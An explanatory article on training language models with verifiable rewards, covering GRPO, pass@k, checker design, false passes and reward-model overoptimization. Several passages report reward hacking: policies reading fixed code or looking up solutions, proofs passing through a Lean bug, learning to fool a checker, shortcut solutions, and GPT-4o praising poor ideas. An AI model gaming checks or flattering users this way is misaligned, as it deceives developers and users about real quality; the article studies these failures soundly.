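# The Limits of Training AI on Verifiable Rewards: Uncheckable Tasks, Sparse Rewards and Credit Assignment

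## How training on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an update to the model's weights makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The cycle repeats with other tasks, often for thousands of updates. Mathematics and programming came first because a program can compare a number with a known answer or run code against tests.

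RLVR comes late in a model's training. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. Most then fine-tune it on worked examples. The base model is the model just before reinforcement learning begins, though some authors use the term only for a model that has just finished pre-training.

### Eight attempts at one problem

In *Lecture 5*, a course lecture on reasoning models, Lambert illustrates the method by asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Suppose a fairly weak model tries this problem eight times.

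The model being trained is called the policy. Given the question and the text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes an attempt by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time, and a complete attempt, with reasoning and a final answer, is called a rollout. Because the sampling is random, eight rollouts from the same policy can all differ. A checker (most papers write "verifier") then extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with the reference answer, 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

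| Rollout | What happened | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight primes, summed correctly | 77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | counted 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | left out 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | left out 2 and 7, counted 9 as a prime | 77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 5 | stopped at 17 | 58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | counted 9 as a prime | 86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | counted 15 as a prime | 92 | 0 | −0.58 |
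| 8 | counted 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.58 |

Rollout 4 makes two errors that cancel out, so its final answer, 77, is still correct. The checker checks only that answer. This is called an outcome reward, which is given once, for the final result, regardless of the reasoning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the setup in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Given a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ produces a token sequence $y$, and a checker returns a reward $r \in \{0,1\}$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward over all prompts, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r]$. For a single prompt, the expected reward is the policy's success rate.

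### From rewards to an update

The last column of the table holds the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than expected. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its size sets the strength. In the simplest form, the update moves the parameters along

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, given the tokens before it. A negative one lowers it.

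"Better than expected" requires an expectation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets one by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation:

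$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance of a 0/1 reward with that mean is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, apart from rounding, because the group's own mean is subtracted from each reward.

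For pass/fail rewards the two values depend only on the success rate $p$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes them as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. If only one of the eight rollouts had been right, it would have received +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each. With seven right the numbers swap over, and the lone failure gets −2.65. So GRPO pushes hard on whatever is rare: the occasional success on a difficult problem, the occasional slip on an easy one. (If all eight get the same reward there is nothing to compare, and the group teaches nothing.)

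GRPO with an outcome reward then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the example, the tokens in rollout 4 that listed 9 as a prime get +1.73, the same as the correct steps in rollout 1. Rollout 3 named seven primes correctly and forgot one, and all of its tokens get −0.58. Some of these errors in credit average out over many rollouts, because counting 9 as a prime will usually lead to a wrong total, but a single group doesn't show which step mattered.

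Two further terms keep the updates from running away. The full objective in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Clipping limits how much the update can gain by changing this ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, there is no further benefit in making a correct rollout more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when sampled. The last term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. According to Lambert, many later maths runs dropped this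 penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, but it is gradually returning for long tasks with many actions.

Mroueh also worked out where repeated rounds of this lead, in an idealized version where every round reaches its exact optimum. With $p = 0.25$ and a strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, the first round multiplies the odds of success by $\exp\big(1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$, or about 10, which raises the success rate from 25% to about 77%. Later rounds settle near 81%. Mroueh proved that the success rate always settles above its starting value if that value is not zero. Real runs take small gradient steps and use far weaker penalties (0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*), so these numbers are only a guide to the direction of change. Real runs also need a starting success rate above zero to improve.

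### Pass@k

A success rate of 25% can look bad or good depending on how many tries the policy gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent rollouts succeeds. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For the policy above, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$.

In practice $p$ is unknown and has to come from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. (It comes out too low on average.) Their alternative is to draw $n \geq k$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes at least one success:

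$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With the eight rollouts above and $k = 4$ this gives 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79, where the naive formula gives 0.68.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had a success rate of 28.8%, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them, so the rates must have been uneven. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of 0.5% per sample, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one correct solution in 100 samples. Averaging pass@k over a benchmark hides much of this variation between problems.

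### Where the method came from

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a model trained to estimate what people would prefer. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2022 with InstructGPT. It fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons between outputs, and then used PPO to train the language model to raise the reward model's score. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) calls these three steps canonical.

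*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the objective from preference training but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the 29,946 prompts were school and competition maths problems, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The training modestly improved the 8-billion-parameter model, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. Adding a reward model's score to the function's output gave worse results than using the function alone.

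The idea behind RLVR is older than the name, and Lambert and colleagues themselves describe it as a simplified form of earlier work on bootstrapping reasoning and learning from code execution. OpenAI's o1, which had also come out in 2024, was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, say the current wave of such training began with that model.

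In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* publicly showed how well the method could work. Its R1-Zero experiment started from a pre-trained model with no fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, and neither judged the reasoning itself. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 updates. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam whose answers are all whole numbers, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rollouts grew much longer during training, and the policy began rechecking its steps and trying alternative approaches without having been shown examples of doing so. R1-Zero combined the checker from *Tülu 3* with the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, which had used a learned reward model. A much stronger starting model and far more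 training probably account for most of the difference from the *Tülu 3* results.

By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert reports in December 2026 that reinforcement learning now on balance takes more computation than pre-training, with large runs using more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks across about a million environments, the settings tasks run in, such as a code repository or a simulated spreadsheet. Lambert's example is Beam, a model from the company Reflection, which used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks of pre-training and about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts, roughly twenty times as many as R1-Zero's.

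Not all of that is RLVR in the strict sense. Lambert says in his course lecture that a clean split between checkable and preference-based rewards is useful for teaching but rare in practice, since developers now mix several kinds of reward in one run. Training still follows the same loop of sampling answers, scoring them, comparing them and updating the model.

### What a checker seems to remove

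A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of the quality they want. Proxies work until training optimizes them too hard. The policy may then start to raise the score without improving the quality developers want, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers had seen this happen, so they did not use learned reward models, whether for whole answers or single steps, in R1's reasoning training. They still needed such models to reward general helpfulness, but they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

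A checker has no learned preferences for a model to exploit. The course notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* say the method "eliminates the proxy problem entirely". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more careful claim that RLVR removes the reward model's errors but leaves one way to fail, which is a solution that passes the check without being correct.

A checker removes the learned proxy, which is a large improvement, but it leaves a smaller gap between passing the check and being right. Rollout 4 passed by luck, and training would still have reinforced it. Policies can also pass by exploiting flaws in the environment. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, and the interviewees most consistently asked for robustness against reward hacking. One described models that looked up the solution, or read later versions of the code repository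 in which someone had already fixed the bug. *Tülu 3* reported over-optimization when the KL penalty was weak, even with simple tests of whether a response obeyed a constraint.

The first limit of this method is that it can be used only where a checker exists. Lambert contrasts the prime-number problem with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where the reply has no number to extract. Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on the subject. R1-Zero was good at mathematics but weak at writing and open-ended questions.

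The second limit is sparse rewards. R1-Zero's rollouts could run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, and the checker gave each rollout a single pass or fail. On a hard problem, nearly every rollout fails, and a pass does not show which steps led to it.

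## What makes an answer checkable

Summing the primes below 20 was easy to check because someone had already written down the answer, 77. Without that number, the problem would still have one correct answer, but the program would have nothing to compare the rollouts with. So how checkable a task is, which is a matter of degree, depends on both the task and what its designers have prepared.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a checker as a function that takes a claimed solution and returns a score between 0 and 1. By its definition, a good checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only correct solutions, and running it takes far less work than attempting a solution. It is also robust under optimization, meaning that a policy trained against it can't find a systematic way to earn reward for wrong answers. The definition should also require a good checker to accept correct solutions,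 because otherwise a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it.

A task is checkable to the degree that someone can build an accurate, inexpensive and robust checker for it. Developers can measure a checker's accuracy and cost on existing rollouts. Robustness is harder to measure because training keeps producing new rollouts and reinforcing the ones that pass.

### Conditions for training on a task

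The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, names five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
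5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. A program can confirm that a proposed packing fits and compute its size, so it can compare any two packings. Most maths and coding checkers don't meet the fifth condition, a continuous score, because they return only pass or fail. Wei replies that averaging pass/fail results over many problems gives a continuous score. That average is useful for grading a policy but doesn't help rank two failed attempts at one hard problem.

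Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy says an AI can practise a task only if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start from the beginning), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). His efficiency condition applies to the attempt as well as the check, whereas Wei's speed condition applies only to the check.

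AI has progressed more slowly at using a computer through its screen than at coding, even though it is easy to see whether an agent ordered the right item. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this is partly because a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular sites, but this takes a lot of labour. Current models need many attempts because they learn so little from each one.

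### Eight tasks compared

| Task | Is there a right answer? | Can a program check an attempt? | Can a policy make thousands of attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum, with an answer key | yes | yes | yes |
| A program, with tests | yes, usually many | yes, as far as the tests reach | yes |
| A proof in prose | yes, it is valid or not | not reliably | yes |
| A proof in Lean | yes | yes | yes |
| An online purchase | yes | yes, from the shop's records | only in a copy of the shop |
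| The facts in a long essay | yes, for most claims | slowly and in part | yes |
| A court case | often disputed | it can read the verdict | no |
| A novel | no agreed one | no | yes |

A question can have a right answer and still be hard to check. Nearly every factual claim in an essay is true or false, but Wei points out that checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. A new diet either improves people's health or doesn't, but finding out takes years.

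A result that is easy for a person to judge can still be impractical to check by hand at the scale of training. Someone with no expertise can quickly tell whether a website works, to take another of Wei's examples. But R1-Zero's training needed about 5.3 million verdicts, which at ten seconds each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

A measurable outcome can also mislead. A program can read a court verdict, but the verdict may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the trial a thousand times with small changes to learn which argument won it. Patel makes the same point about building a business or winning an election, and doubts that practice on repeatable tasks will fully make up for these limits. Sales figures for novels measure something other than literary quality. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the time people spend watching videos,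 which a program can measure perfectly and training can raise whether or not the videos are any good.

Readers disagree about what makes a novel good, so there is no agreed standard to check one against. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into those where a program can compute the answer itself, those where it can check an answer given some extra information, and those where people disagree even when fully informed. For tasks in the last group, no checker that returns one fixed verdict can be right by everyone's standard. Developers can split the judgement into a rubric of smaller criteria, but someone still has to choose them.

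### Preparing a task, and what stays unchecked

The simplest way to make an answer checkable is to prepare an answer key. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls the key privileged information because the checker has it and the policy doesn't. Checking a short numerical answer to a competition problem is trivial with the key and almost as hard as solving the problem without it. But the reasoning stays unchecked, and the key itself may be wrong.

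Test suites check programs only on the inputs that someone thought to test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers used 80 times as many tests for the 164 problems once used to evaluate Codex. Many programs that had passed the original tests were therefore wrong.

Designers can check the work of an agent that acts in the world by comparing databases. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks a model acting as a travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The model looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request. The transcript looks fine, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

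ThinkingBox catches this by starting each attempt from the same records, in which the field is empty and the support ticket is open. The model can change the records only through the task's tools, and a simulated customer supplies details when asked. Afterwards, a program compares a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of the final database with a hash of the correct one. The attempt passes only if the booking contains the request and the ticket is marked solved with the right resolution.

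ThinkingBox doesn't check the order of the tool calls. A test that required the model to fetch the booking, then the customer's profile, then change the booking would reject a model that sensibly skipped the profile. Comparing end states accepts any sequence of calls, but it misses whatever the database doesn't record. For example, the model should also tell the customer that a quiet room is subject to availability. Because there are many ways to word that, ThinkingBox uses a judge model, a language model prompted to grade outputs, only for this check.

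Microsoft built ThinkingBox to evaluate models, but it can also supply rewards for training. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version with a pass/fail reward that reports infrastructure failures separately, so that a crashed server doesn't count as a failed attempt. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic environments, also backed by databases, whose states supply training rewards.

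A mathematical proof written in prose needs an expert to check it. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel can check every step. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic tools raised 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings, and the same problem can appear in several variants, but 398 come with a machine-checked demonstration of the fault. Some statements left out a condition, and others contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A statement can also look right to a mathematician but mean something else because of Lean's conventions.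 For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, had the advantage of using a formal statement from Lean's standard mathematics library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted that statement, and two tools confirmed that the 17-million-line proof established exactly that statement, so nobody had to read the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. That is much longer than Wei's few seconds, but short for a problem that had been open since 1859.

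Even here, someone has to trust the checking software. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other Lean checkers, largely because AI models had become good at finding them. The community responded with more independent checkers, including one that is itself formally verified. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug, outside the kernel, that let Lean report success without the kernel checking the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

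### False passes and false failures

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false failure). The false pass rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false failure rate $m$ is the share of right answers that fail. The two rates can differ a lot for the same checker.

Programs that compare a final answer with a key usually err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used maths checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. In one example, a checker fails to recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". The problem got worse with stronger models, whose right answers to harder questions are more difficult to match. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to ordinary words in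 the answer or the key, and adds that developers often leave hard-to-match problems out of training.

Test suites tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and report that an automated attacker produced a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was deliberately searching for flaws, so this rate overstates how often an ordinary policy would stumble on one, although training is also a search for whatever passes the tests.

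Even a small false-pass rate matters when real success is rare. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the checker passes 2% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. About 20 of the wrong ones pass. If all 10 right ones pass too, there are about 30 rewards, and two thirds of them are undeserved. In general, with a true success rate of $p$, the undeserved share is

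$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-m)\,p}.$$

With the same checker and a success rate of 25%, only about 6% of rewards go to wrong answers. So Huang and colleagues' figure of more than 99% would not apply to problems that the policy almost never solves. If the checker also rejects 14% of right answers, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers rises to about 70% at a success rate of 1%.

A policy can still learn the right thing when two thirds of its rewards are undeserved, depending on which wrong answers pass. If wrong answers pass at random, each has a 2% chance of a reward, while a right answer always gets one, so training still favours right answers on average. The undeserved rewards are spread across many unrelated mistakes and mostly add noise. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the learning signal by $1 - f - m$, here 0.98. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens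 the signal further.

Now suppose the wrong answers that pass all use the same trick, such as printing the tests' expected outputs. The trick earns a reward every time. It also starts out twice as common as the real solution, so training reinforces it more often. As it spreads, the false-pass rate climbs far above 2%.

Experiments support the distinction. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance varies. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the survey, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" cut pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

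A checker's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether the policy will learn to fool it. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which raised the trained policy's best average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. A model they then fine-tuned specifically to check answers was more accurate on existing rollouts, but the policy learned to fool it during training and scored at most 55.6%.

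### Right answers by invalid methods

Some answers match the key even though the solution doesn't establish them. Such an answer is a false pass if the designers want sound reasoning, but not if they only want correct answers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in science and mathematics. It counted a correct solution as a "solution hack" if it replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or extending a pattern from a few cases. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions. A panel of language models, calibrated on some of those labels, then judged 3,528 solutions from eleven models. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers came from shortcuts. The share of all solutions that took shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last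 Exam, a very hard benchmark.

The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, so Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. If both error rates held across all problems, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The false-flag rate must be much lower on easy problems, though, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions there. The increase in shortcuts with difficulty seems more reliable than any single percentage.

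The definition is also debatable, because some of the solutions it flags are sound arguments that take an unintended route. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct.

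Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts. The study tested only models that were already trained, but a training reward based on the final answer alone would have given full credit to correct answers reached through shortcuts.

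### How well verifier's law holds up

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular. There are therefore few of them to compare with. Karpathy's observation that maths and code have advanced faster than creative and strategic work is better evidence, since it compares the two kinds of task.

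Computer use fits the law less well. If Patel is right, a task can be easy to check and still hard to train on, so the definition of "verifiable" has to include Karpathy's conditions about repeated attempts. "Proportional" is also too exact, since nobody has a common scale for verifiability. The law's second sentence, that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI", doesn't say when. Factoring a very large number, for example, is easy to check by multiplication, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how to improve. Wei also predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, which is easier to test.

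A deeper objection is that checking isn't always easier than solving. It is easy to write a program that stops, for example, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. The familiar examples on the other side, such as Sudoku, come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how quickly a computer can check a solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that using language models as checkers helped more on Sudoku than on matrix multiplication or factual recall, where checking takes much the same knowledge as solving. (A program has a shortcut for matrices: multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results.)

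Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that in most web-research tasks, models needed fewer tool calls to check an answer than to find it, and the gap grew with difficulty. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes documented cases where models generate better than they verify. In open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that the share of its own steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it got right. That is a low bar, since a model could make the two shares equal by approving every step.

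Much of this objection doesn't apply to RLVR, because training doesn't require checking to be easier in principle than solving. It requires either someone who has done the hard part beforehand, by writing the answer key or the tests, or a computer that can redo the work with little compute. Wei's example of a task with no asymmetry between solving and checking is adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes a person as long to check as to do, but a program can simply add them again.

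The objection is stronger when nobody can prepare an answer key, especially when the claim is that something is absent, such as a security hole in a program or a false statement in an essay. The checker has to look everywhere, because one hidden flaw makes the answer wrong. Designers can ask the policy to supply evidence that is easy to check, such as a Lean proof of a theorem. Citations help someone check an essay one claim at a time, but that person still has to read the sources and decide whether they support each claim.

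## Preferences and reference answers as rewards

Confirming every claim in an essay doesn't show whether it reads well or helps the person who asked for it. For example, one good explanation of opportunity cost might use the story of a student who gives up a year's wages to study. Another might define it as the value of the best alternative forgone, then work through a table of numbers. The two may not share a single sentence, so a checker that used one as its answer key would fail the other.

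A program can check some features of a reply, such as its length or the absence of a banned word, and *Tülu 3* used such constraints in training. But an explanation can satisfy all of them and still be dull and confusing. Readers disagree about what else makes a reply good. A beginner may need a story, while an economist finds it slow and prefers a definition.

Helpfulness is also hard to measure because much of the benefit comes after the conversation ends. An explanation helped if the student can solve next week's exercise, but the developer almost never sees that. The developer gets at most a thumbs-up, which a student can give while feeling sure of an idea they have misunderstood. Testing students a week later would give better evidence, but nobody could do that for millions of rollouts.

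So developers reward a proxy they can measure. They can train a model to predict which reply people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward, or they can take a reply someone has already written and reward the policy for reasoning that makes that reply likely.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference training usually starts from comparisons: someone reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. A reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the probability that a reader prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between the scores:

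$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the probability that a reader prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by a noise level before calculating the probability. With a noise level of 2, readers choose less consistently, and the same gap gives a probability of only 0.62.

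Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices more probable. The loss for one comparison is $-\log P$ of the observed choice. If the reader picked A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the reader picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap by about 2.7 times as much. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the updates cancel and the gap stays at 1.

That gap could mean that A is slightly better and readers sometimes make mistakes, or that A suits 73% of readers and the other 27% have good reasons to prefer B. We can't tell which from the votes alone, and a policy trained on the score learns to write like A for everyone.

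The score then replaces the checker's 0 or 1, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. The reward model can score responses to any prompt, including ones that no person has judged. Training it requires comparisons, and its scores reflect what the people (or models) who made those comparisons tended to choose.

### When training pushes the score too far

Measuring how far a policy can safely optimize such a score would take a huge number of fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against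 each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They optimized in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

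where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how fast the damage builds up. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond twice that distance the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

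Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. An explicit KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality keeps rising with the proxy score. For quality to decline, the noise must have a different distribution, or the proxy's errors must get worse in the unusual replies that optimization reaches. The keyword "python" caused the same kind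 of problem for a checker, because training reinforces a dependable error once a policy finds it.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the fitted constants are history. Aouad and colleagues returned to the question with newer models and asked how far more comparisons would help. Their answer starts from a simple limit. Each comparison involves two replies, so $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and the data give no reason to favour any reply outside that set. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ random replies beats the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. This leads to the bound

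$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

The gain therefore grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best stopping point for each proxy. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted the peak gains of the smallest proxy with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. A $\log M$ curve fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact form. The bound also suggests that developers should increase how far they let the policy drift only as fast as $\log M$ grows.

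Both studies treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure the problems that arise when a proxy copies a judge imperfectly, but not those caused by the judge's own faults. OpenAI encountered such faults after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon reported that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged rash decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

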